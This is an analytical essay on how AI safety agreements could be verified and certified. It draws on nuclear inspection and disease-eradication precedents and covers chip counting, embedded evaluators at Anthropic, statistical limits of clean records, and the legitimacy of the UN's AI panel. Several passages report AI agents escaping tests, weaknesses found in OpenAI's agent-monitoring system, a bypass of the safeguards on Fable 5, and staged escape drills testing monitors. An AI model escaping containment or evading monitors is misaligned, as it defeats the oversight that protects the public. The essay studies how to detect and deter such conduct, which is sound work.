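AI chips are the closest equivalent in AI to plutonium. An inspector could check a company's records against the chips it holds, much as inspectors account for the material in a plutonium plant. The chip count would have no measurement error, because each chip can carry a serial number and chips are counted whole, whereas small amounts of plutonium can be lost in a plant's pipes.

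Governments would then have to decide how many missing chips matter. Let C be the number of calculations needed to train a model of concern, r the useful calculations one chip does per second, and T the time inspectors have to notice the loss. The number of chips that could finish the training within that time is

N = C ÷ (r × T)

This example sets C at 10^26, the threshold in California's law. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in a well-run training job. If inspectors have three months, or 7.9 million seconds, N is about 32,000 chips. If they have a year, N is only about 8,000. Less frequent inspections therefore have to be much more thorough.

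The IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium has lasted for decades because plutonium's properties don't change. The AI threshold would shrink as software improves. If better software cuts the compute needed by two thirds each year, the threshold would fall from 32,000 chips to about 11,000 after one year and 3,600 after two, even if chips get no faster. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to tighten its limits quickly, as the ozone treaty has.

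Inspectors could look at more than chips:

| What inspectors check | What they can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many an owner has, and where | What the chips compute, and whether there are undeclared ones |
| Data centres | Location, size and power use | Whether the machines are training a model or serving customers |
| Training runs | Whether the developer's records match what the chips did | How capable or dangerous the resulting model is |
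| Internal deployment | Which unreleased models staff use, since when and for what | What rivals are using |
| Incidents | What a company recorded and how it responded | What nobody noticed |

Data centres are the easiest of these to see from outside. Running 32,000 H100s takes about 45 megawatts, enough for a fair-sized town, and the largest sites use many times that. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and electricity companies know how much power the sites use. Internal deployment, by contrast, is almost impossible to see without people on the inside.

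### Checking what a data centre computes

If a treaty limits training but allows companies to keep serving customers, inspectors need to know whether chips are training models or serving customers. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a method in which chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training, including the data and code. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen segments of the training and check whether the results matched the next snapshot.

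They wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips in a data centre were doing forbidden work, the chance that a random sample of n chips would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^n, which reaches 95% at about 300 chips. That number is nearly the same for a centre with 30,000 chips as for one with 300,000. But the chips would need tamper-resistant hardware so that the snapshots could be trusted. The sample also covers only declared chips. As in Iraq, checking that a declaration is correct doesn't show that it is complete, so the method depends on a reliable count of chips.

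*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a writer who stresses not being an expert, reports that tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. This is crude but fairly easy to check, because a data centre that is switched off uses little power and gives off little heat. It would also cut off many of the people who now use AI every week. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on, and David argues that having these tools closer to ready would make a treaty less disruptive and therefore more likely.

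*AI 2040* relies more on openness. If all AI research has to be public, any secret laboratory breaks the rules, so inspectors who found one wouldn't have to prove that its work was dangerous. Openness would also make it harder for a company to mislead people about its progress, because outside researchers could check its claims. But governments would still have to search for undeclared chips and data centres to find secret laboratories.

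*AI 2040* leaves little time to develop verification tools. The deal in its scenario comes in 2029, and it says that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Somebody would have to build and test the tools before the deal, when no treaty yet required them.

### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would have continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors, and he wants governments to require it of them too.

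In October, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators, and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

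The precedent is banking, where government examiners work on site all year round at the largest American banks. The bank doesn't choose them, and the law entitles them to its records, including commercially sensitive ones. They keep most of what they learn confidential, so the public has to trust their judgment. METR has no such legal right to Anthropic's records. Anthropic invited it and could presumably ask it to leave. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, which might bring the arrangement closer to the banking model.

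Even examiners with legal powers can fail, and being able to see a problem from the inside does not by itself give them the authority to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had already listed 31 problems that the bank had not fixed.

Embedded evaluators are best placed to catch a company that breaks its own rules or plays down an incident. They can also test whether a safeguard works. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But evaluators can't see inside a competitor that hasn't let them in, and six people can't follow everything at a company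 of Anthropic's size. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says access is of limited use without the right expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the most detailed example so far of such access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held around fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data, headcount and records of how employees use AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

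METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Most of the team agreed on this estimate. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They did not find that AI was improving itself without people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at the company saw signs that it might soon do so.

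The public learned more because METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic had written that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it would have been more informative to say "about two".

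This mattered because Anthropic uses such a factor as a warning sign. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading the assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the models seemed to have crossed it already (quoted by Mowshowitz).

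### What an outside reader can infer

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The main public figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's capability index, where scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. The public numbers alone therefore fit a small speedup almost as well as a near-tripling, and METR's confidence in a figure around two depends partly on the redacted evidence.

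Readers then have to decide how far to trust METR, and they have some reasons to trust it. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague review that person's work. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic before, which suggests that it isn't only trying to please the company. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

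METR, for its part, needs Anthropic's goodwill to do such work again, and it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies by criticising redactions. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If it had been published, other experts could have debated what it showed, though that would not have settled the question.

Anthropic's agreement with the findings is harder to interpret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made METR's harder to check. Admitting to crossing a dangerous threshold would normally go against a company's interest, but Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, and investors may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed.

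METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between improving capabilities and making models safe, but Anthropic dropped this part of the study midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. This may be the most important gap, because that division is the first thing to check to find out whether the company is using a slower pace to catch up on safety, as Amodei has promised.

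In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verification is premature because companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. An inspector can check that a vault contains 446 kg of plutonium, but not that a model's risk is "low". She wants companies and evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell tough evaluators from friendly ones. She is right that the claims have to become more precise, but companies could already make some of them precise. An evaluator could confirm this year how many chips a company has, when its staff began using a model and how much compute went to safety.

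### Secrecy, copies and refusal

Companies have real secrets, and AI methods are unusually easy to steal because a few sentences can save a competitor months of work. Publishing everything METR saw might have helped competitors speed up, which would defeat the purpose. But an inspector can confirm a fact without publishing the details behind it. OPCW inspectors can set their instruments to report only the chemicals relevant to the treaty, so a factory's other recipes stay private. An AI evaluator could publish the share of compute spent on safety without describing any experiments. When a company and an evaluator disagree about a redaction, an independent referee should decide instead of the company, which currently decides despite its stake in the outcome.

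Inspection also creates security risks. Every extra person with access to a model is another person a thief could bribe or hack, and an accurate list of data centres would help anyone planning to bomb them. Iran makes this second argument about its uranium. The argument is especially strong for the mutually assured compute destruction in *AI 2040*, because a government that feared a first strike might want to hide some of its chips. The risk of theft is easier to limit. METR did its work at Anthropic from records and interviews, although reproducing some tests would require the model itself.

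Software is much easier to copy than plutonium, and no inspector can prove that a copied model does not exist. Inspectors can count the chips needed to train a frontier model or run a very large number of agents, but they would probably miss a single copy running on a few machines. Verification is therefore more useful for preventing the next dangerous model than for containing one already in circulation. The checks have to come before a company releases a model for download, because the copies cannot be recalled afterward.

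Some governments will refuse inspections. In 1993 the IAEA noticed that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match the evidence and asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors gave the world thirteen years' warning but could not make anyone act on it. An agreement can at least specify the penalties for refusing in advance, so that governments don't have to negotiate them during a crisis.

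For AI, the obvious penalty is losing access to new chips. No country makes the most advanced ones alone. The machines that print them come from the Netherlands, most of the manufacturing is in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. Together, these three countries could make inspection a condition of sale, even for the two leading AI powers. That would put pressure on China but probably not on the United States, because all three depend on it for their defence.

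## Deciding when success may be declared

Even when a country lets inspectors in, they can usually report only that they found nothing wrong. Someone then has to decide whether that is enough to declare success. Health officials have made this decision about smallpox, polio and measles, with very different results.

### Certifying the end of smallpox

The World Health Organization defined smallpox eradication as "the elimination of clinical illness caused by variola virus". It chose illness because people could check for it, whereas nobody could have confirmed that every laboratory freezer was free of the virus. Almost everyone who spread smallpox was visibly sick and no animal carried it, so if nobody was ill, the virus had stopped spreading.

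In 1967 a WHO expert group decided that at least two years of active surveillance had to pass after a country's last known smallpox case before eradication could be declared there. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in a history of the campaign, says the group chose this figure arbitrarily and without much discussion. Experience later supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found outbreaks after they thought the disease had stopped spreading, but never more than 34 weeks after.

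Each of the highest-risk countries wrote a report on its last cases and its surveillance. A commission of foreign experts then spent up to a few weeks in the country and chose for itself which villages to visit. It could conclude only that it was satisfied, or that it would be once the country had taken specific further steps.

The first commission, for South America in 1973, did poor work. Brazil insisted that its own secretary of public health chair it, and the members examined the records superficially, although their conclusion proved correct. For Indonesia the next year, WHO asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, because neighbouring countries had the most to lose from a mistake. Both nominees arrived doubting that smallpox was gone, and WHO welcomed this because sceptics who changed their minds would convince other people.

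WHO also had a stake in the result, so in 1978 it set up a Global Commission of outside scientists to judge whether smallpox had been eradicated worldwide. Seventy-nine countries needed special review. International commissions certified 63 of them, and the Global Commission assessed the other 16 from expert visits or detailed reports. Another 121 countries and territories signed statements that they had seen no smallpox for at least two years.

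The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. The Global Commission certified eradication in December 1979, and on 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, declared smallpox gone. Governments could then stop vaccinating. But WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) describes a five-year follow-up programme, intended partly to calm fears that the disease might return.

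### Why surveillance had to come first

In 1971 smallpox broke out in a refugee camp in West Bengal. Neither the Indian government nor WHO knew about the outbreak until an American epidemiologist recognised the disease in television news footage of the camp. In Indonesia, local officials concealed cases because they feared punishment for failing to control them. A lack of reported cases could therefore mean that a country had no smallpox, that nobody was looking for it, or that people were hiding it.

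Two years without a reported smallpox case can be strong or weak evidence that a country is free of the disease, depending on how well health workers search. Suppose smallpox survives in a single chain, with each patient infecting one other about 16 days later. That makes about 45 cases in two years. If health workers have a 10% chance of noticing each case, the chance that they miss all 45 is 0.9^45, or about 1%, so finding none is strong evidence that the disease is gone. If they notice only 1% of cases, the chance of missing them all is 64%, and finding none is almost no evidence.

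WHO therefore checked the search teams' work as well as looking for smallpox. Severe smallpox usually leaves permanent facial scars, so a team examining children of all ages should find pockmarks on some of the older ones, from the years when the disease was common. If a team found none, its work was suspect. The age of the youngest scarred child also showed when the last infections had occurred.

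*Smallpox* reports the results of pockmark surveys in India in 1977. National teams found no pockmarks among 271,897 preschool children and 38 scarred children among 224,297 schoolchildren. The international commission found none among 3,139 preschool children and 18 scarred children among 26,665 schoolchildren. The commission's rate for schoolchildren was four times the national teams' rate, probably because such commissions concentrated on the places most likely to have had smallpox.

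In 1978 WHO also offered $1,000 to the first person to report a new case spread from person to person, but nobody ever collected it. Supervisors had long asked villagers whether they knew about such rewards, because those who didn't had probably not met a search team.

The certification was not perfect. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*, a historical study of the campaign in Bhutan, argues that the country's report was deliberately vague to reassure the certifiers about uneven data. In the mid-1960s, several years after it had supposedly stopped the disease, China had outbreaks that it did not report to WHO until 1984. But smallpox makes people ill, so it could not have spread unnoticed for long, and the verdict could be right despite some bad records.

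### Polio's missed deadlines

In 1988 governments resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. They missed that deadline and several later ones. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI, 2017) reported only six wild polio cases worldwide in 2017 by early July. Eradication looked close, but Africanews' *Two down one to go WHO celebrates eradication of wild polio virus* (2019) reported 88 cases in 2019 by October. There were 99 in 2024. The initiative then planned to stop transmission in 2026. In November 2025 its independent certification commission called this "highly unlikely" and ruled out certification before 2029 (GPEI, *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission*, 2026).

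Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so the virus can spread for months before it paralyses anyone. This is one reason the traditional rule required three years without wild polio instead of two. GPEI's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* explains that the commission recommended a more flexible approach in 2022 because sewage testing and genetic analysis could now provide the same confidence sooner. Better detection can shorten the wait. But when the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan closed in October 2025, Afghanistan could no longer send samples to the laboratory in Islamabad, so its low case count for those weeks was much weaker evidence that the virus was not spreading.

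Polio also shows the danger of acting on a verdict without noticing how narrow it is. In 2015 the commission correctly certified that wild type 2 poliovirus was gone, and the following year countries removed type 2 from their routine oral vaccine. The live virus in that vaccine can occasionally regain its ability to paralyse people, and such strains spread as immunity fell. They caused 448 cases in 2024.

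### A status that can be lost

A country has *eliminated* measles when the virus no longer spreads continuously within its borders, even if travellers still bring it in. The Americas became the first region to eliminate measles in 2016, lost that status after outbreaks in Venezuela and Brazil, and regained it in 2024. Canada lost its status in November 2025 because the virus had circulated there for at least twelve months, and the region lost its status as a result. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) says a country must stop such transmission for twelve consecutive months to regain its status.

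On 17 November 2026 the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their measles elimination status too. In each country, a commission found that the same strain had spread continuously for at least twelve months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). By then the Americas had confirmed 58,213 cases and 82 deaths that year. Canada, however, had stopped the outbreak that led to its own loss of status (7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026)).

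PAHO (2026) counted 28,543 cases in Guatemala in the first 28 weeks of the year and only 82 in Bolivia, yet Guatemala kept its status and Bolivia lost it. This is because the rule is based on how long one strain spreads, not how many people catch it. That is a sensible way to tell whether a disease has become established again, but a poor guide to where children are in most danger.

The process was also slow. The American outbreak began in January 2025, so the twelve months could have ended in January 2026. PAHO first scheduled a review of the United States and Mexico for April. According to its *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026), it then moved the review to the commission's regular meeting in November to simplify the schedule. Until then both countries remained officially free of endemic measles. A delay like that would be far more dangerous with AI, because several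 new generations of models could appear during it.

### What a clean record can prove

An AI developer that has never caused a catastrophe may cite that record as evidence that its systems are safe. Statisticians can estimate how strong this evidence is with a shortcut called the *rule of three*.

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

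(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. By this standard, a developer would need about 30,000 system-years without a failure to show that a system's yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. If 20 systems shared a worldwide ceiling of 1 in 10,000 equally, each system's risk would have to be below 1 in 200,000, and showing that for one system would take about 600,000 system-years without a failure.

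A developer could complete 30,000 system-years in eleven days by running a million copies of its model, but the copies would not be independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they all share a flaw that appears only when a model gets control of something important, such as a bank's payment system. For that flaw, all the copies together count as a single trial, which doesn't start until one of them gets such control. If they spend the eleven days answering emails, the chance that they share the flaw is still 1%.

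AI systems also change too quickly to build up a long record. Even if 10,000 copies counted as independent, a company that replaced its model after six months would have only 5,000 system-years, enough to show that the risk is below about 1 in 1,700. The record would start again from zero with the new model unless the company could show that whatever made the old one safe also applies to the new one.

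Anyone who looks at the historical record will find no human extinction, however high the risk was, because nobody would be left to record one.

Evaluators can learn more from near misses, which are more common and leave witnesses. If they could show that at most 1 in 100 escapes would lead to irreversible harm, they would then need to show only that a system's yearly chance of an escape is below 1 in 100, which takes about 300 system-years without an escape. The estimated share of escapes that lead to irreversible harm would still depend on argument, and it could rise as models become more capable.

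Near misses have also occurred. Anthropic's 141,000 cybersecurity test runs included three escapes. With three failures, the 3 in the formula becomes about 7.8, which gives an upper limit of about 1 escape in 18,000 runs. Even this limit assumes that the failures were independent, but all three had the same cause.

### Final, provisional or no known breach

Smallpox could be declared eradicated because the virus was gone from the population and nobody was making more. AI developers keep making new systems, and a finding about this year's models doesn't cover next year's, so they could never give a final verdict on a development path while it continues, however good its record.

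The weakest verdict worth giving is "no known breach", which means that people looked for violations of the agreed conditions and found none. It has some value if they also show what their search would have caught, as the smallpox teams did, but it doesn't establish that the conditions are strict enough. A commission could not truthfully give even this verdict on containment for 2026, because OpenAI's agents escaped from tests twice.

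At most, a commission could declare success in AI development provisionally, with an expiry date. It would need safety cases that had survived serious attempts to refute them and evidence that the search for failures worked. The measles delay shows why the expiry date matters. A country keeps its measles status until a commission meets and withdraws it, so postponing the meeting helps a country that no longer deserves the status. If a verdict on AI expired automatically, the developers would have the strongest reason to get the next review done on time.

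At the current pace of AI development, a declaration of success should probably last no more than six months, and it should end sooner if a model crosses an agreed threshold. This requires a permanent body. *National, Regional and Global Certification Bodies for Polio Eradication* (Datta, Tangermann and colleagues, 2017) describes one way to organise it, with national, regional and global commissions that meet regularly to review the data.

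### A model verdict

Here is a verdict on an imaginary agreement among six companies, with invented figures.

> The companies may continue under their present safeguards until 31 December 2028. We provisionally find that their models together carry a risk of irreversible harm below the agreed ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year. We make no finding on benefit, because four countries have not supplied household data. We examined 14 models, including unreleased ones, that the companies trained or used between 1 January and 30 June 2028. We did not examine military systems, models that anyone can download, or companies outside the agreement. Outside specialists tried to refute the companies' safety cases, and every flaw they found has been repaired. Inspectors' chip counts matched the companies' records. We staged 400 escapes without warning the monitoring staff, who caught 391. The companies reported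 seven real escapes, and we found an eighth in their logs. None caused serious harm. We have high confidence that staff would notice an escape like those we staged, but low confidence that no model has a harmful goal, so our finding depends on containment and monitoring. Ten of our twelve members put the yearly risk between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 15,000, though these figures are judgements rather than measurements. The other two members would have withheld this verdict. They put the risk at about 1 in 3,000, because all six companies use similar training methods and one flaw could defeat every monitor. This verdict ends at once if a company trains a model above the agreed capability threshold, refuses an inspection, weakens a safeguard without our consent, or takes more than 30 days to notice an escape. It also ends if staff catch fewer than 95% of staged escapes in any monthly drill. Any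 three members may call a vote to withdraw it for another reason.

The staged escapes test whether the search works, as the scarred schoolchildren did in India, because a working search has to find them. Unlike the pockmarks, they cover only what people thought to stage, so the one real escape that the companies missed may be the most useful fact in the document. Only eight real escapes are known, so missing one is a much worse rate than in the drills, though eight is too few to be sure.

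Every member of the Global Commission signed the certificate declaring smallpox eradicated. Requiring unanimity for AI would probably lead to vaguer wording, since experts disagree so much about the risk. Publishing dissenting opinions lets a government with less tolerance for risk side with the minority.

### Complacency and fatigue

Some people will object that even a provisional verdict makes everyone relax. Companies would quote the finding in their advertising and leave out the dissent, and governments would move on to other problems. This has happened with diseases. Indonesia's government had to be persuaded to keep looking for smallpox once it believed the disease was gone. The Americas regained their measles elimination status in 2024, but according to PAHO, an average of 79% of children there had received the second vaccine dose that year. Preventing outbreaks takes 95%, and the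 region lost the status a year later.

People also relax when nothing has gone wrong for a while, so refusing to give any verdict wouldn't solve this. Judging the safeguards as well as the record would help more. Under the model verdict, a company that cut its monitoring staff and then failed a drill would lose its approval before anything escaped. According to Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026), PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, warned countries not to treat their measles status as a trophy they can win once and keep. An expiry date on the verdict reminds people that it has to be renewed.

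The opposite worry is that people will stop supporting a goal if nobody ever declares it reached. In 2025, the polio certification commission said it was worried about the campaign's sharply declining resources, although general cuts to foreign aid probably explain much of the decline. The smallpox campaign could promise governments that they would eventually stop paying for vaccination. AI safeguards have no such end date, so they have to bring benefits along the way. For example, a company could receive permission to move to the next stage when it gets a provisional verdict, and would have to wait until then.

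Officials can also celebrate achievements that later events won't undo. The polio campaign certified the end of wild types 2 and 3 while type 1 was still spreading. For AI, one such achievement might be the first full year in which every frontier developer admitted inspectors. But the 448 polio cases of 2024 are a reason not to remove a safeguard when celebrating an achievement.

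## Who is entitled to judge

Twelve commissioners wrote the imaginary verdict on six AI companies. Even if all twelve were excellent scientists, their expertise wouldn't explain why a farmer in Bolivia should have to live with the danger they accepted. *Legitimacy* is the right to make a decision that binds other people. It differs from power, since a government can often make people obey without having the right to.

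Proposals for AI often combine three jobs that a driving test keeps separate. The government has decided that sixteen minor faults are too many, the examiner counts the learner's faults, and the police stop people who drive without a licence. An examiner who also chose the limit would be no better at counting faults and would face pressure from learners' parents to raise it. With frontier AI, the companies know most about whether their models meet a criterion, and a few governments have the power to enforce one, but nobody yet has a good claim to set one for the whole world.

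### Four theories of who may decide

International law relies mainly on the consent of states. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so the United States may refuse an AI treaty, just as it has declined to join the Law of the Sea Convention. But the principle of consent also weakens the case of a country that refuses. Kenya never agreed to share the risk from a model trained in California, and the American government has no right to accept that risk on behalf of Kenyans. Even a state's consent can be weak evidence of real agreement, because many governments don't speak for their people and poor countries often sign treaties that they had little chance to shape.

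Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken strictly, this would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. That is absurd for a town's bus routes but about right for a technology that might kill everyone. Patients whose diseases AI might cure have as good a claim to a say as people who fear extinction, because a ban would affect them too, so the principle doesn't automatically favour caution. A say can't be a veto, because one person in eight billion could then block either development or a ban.

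A third theory gives authority to experts. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that you have reason to obey someone if doing so would help you act on your own reasons better than deciding for yourself would. Passengers, for example, do better to let the pilot fly the plane, though the pilot doesn't choose the destination. This is a good argument for letting specialists decide whether a monitor catches enough escapes, but not for letting them choose the goals of AI development. The philosopher David Estlund objected to rule by experts by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Outsiders also can't easily tell which AI experts to trust when one puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and another at almost zero.

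The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for global institutions in 2006. They thought the consent of states was too weak a test and that a world democracy was out of reach. In their view, an institution has a right to rule if it meets these conditions:

- Democratic states continue to consent to it.
- It does not take part in serious violations of human rights.
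- It achieves something people could not get without it, and no clearly better alternative is available.
- It follows its own rules and pursues the goals it claims to have.
- It gives outsiders enough reliable information to challenge both its performance and its aims.

An AI agency could meet the consent condition without China, because Buchanan and Keohane count only the consent of democracies. But it would struggle to show that it achieved much, since Chinese developers could carry on as before. American refusal would weaken its case on both consent and effectiveness.

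Suppose a Californian company wants to train a model that carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe. Under all of these theories, the company may not decide alone. Under the consent theory, the US government may allow it, but other countries can protest that they never agreed to the risk. Under the all-affected principle, everybody gets a say. Experts may decide whether the estimate is right, but not whether the risk is acceptable. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, no existing institution is fit to rule on it.

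Drivers impose risks on strangers, but they accept the same risk from one another, most adults may drive, and elected legislatures wrote the rules. Very few people could ever train a frontier model, so the risk goes almost entirely from developers to everyone else. If a developer cited driving to defend imposing that risk, the comparison would support licensing developers more than leaving them alone.

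### Companies, governments and evaluators

Companies can claim to know the most about their AI systems, because they have the models, the logs and the people who built them. They also have a lot of money at stake in the answer. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues accepted that company decisions on the most powerful systems need strong public oversight. They wanted people around the world to set the limits for AI democratically, but admitted that they did not know how to design a process for this. OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with such processes. Three years later, the company is proposing limits on superintelligence that people around the world still cannot vote on.

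National governments have a better claim within their own borders, at least where voters can remove them. Governments can also fine or close a company, and some have built expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models.

A national government can already restrict access to AI models, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. After receiving a report that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and use the model to find software vulnerabilities, the department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic disputed the report but switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the review was meant to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to the Kurdish news outlet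 Rudaw. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the suspension lasted 18 days and that officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion.

The order worked, and much faster than a treaty body would have. But without a process set out in law, nobody could know in advance what would count as safe enough, and foreign customers had no say in a decision that cut them off. A government that wants its own companies to win is also a poor judge of whether they are developing AI too fast.

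Independent evaluators such as METR have much of the companies' knowledge and less stake in the result. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll of about 3,100 American adults, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, more than chose the government or the companies. But evaluators depend on companies to invite them, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed, and the public did not elect them. They can credibly judge whether a model meets a criterion, but they have no special right to set the criterion.

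### The UN's scientific panel

The panel that investigated the Hugging Face incident has the widest membership of any scientific body on AI. The UN General Assembly set it up by consensus in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't join. They write one report a year, which should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can publish shorter briefs in between. They could never judge a whole development path by themselves, because they may not examine military AI, which can be just as dangerous as civilian AI.

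More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 over strong American objections (Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). The members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

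The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot set or enforce rules, and the UN does not review or approve its findings, so it could serve only as an examiner. The panel wrote its preliminary report (2026) in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Its central warning was that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities.

The report finds that companies largely design the methods for testing their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. More research can't remove this dilemma, because somebody still has to decide how much evidence is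 enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be.

The report attracted criticism within days. Tucker and colleagues object that it describes a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point, although the panel's task includes recording disagreement. They also note that the panel warns against relying on developers' self-assessments but bases many of its own capability claims on evidence from developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. A law modelled on such a definition could make it harder to hold a developer responsible.

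### Members' ties to the AI industry

Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* reported that one of the four is a senior director at Google DeepMind and another is a principal research scientist at Microsoft. A panel with nobody from industry would know less about how companies train models, so including these four is defensible if readers know who they are and they stay out of decisions about their employers.

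The Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their terms. It does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, or members with conflicts to step aside. The July report named the panel's donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. It gave no amounts or conditions for the donations and included no declarations by individual members.

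On 25 September, four days after the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident, a British newspaper reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts", according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026).

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a finding, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong. The brief was also harsh on OpenAI, so it is hard to see it as a favour to the company. Ties to such funders could lead a scientist to go easy on OpenAI or to give too much weight to catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, for instance, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has paid for much of the research on how AI could go catastrophically wrong. Before the newspaper's report, Tucker and colleagues already suspected something like a bias towards catastrophe.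 They don't doubt the members' integrity, but they ask why the July report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, in line with some prominent members' research interests, and gave less space to the harms of existing systems.

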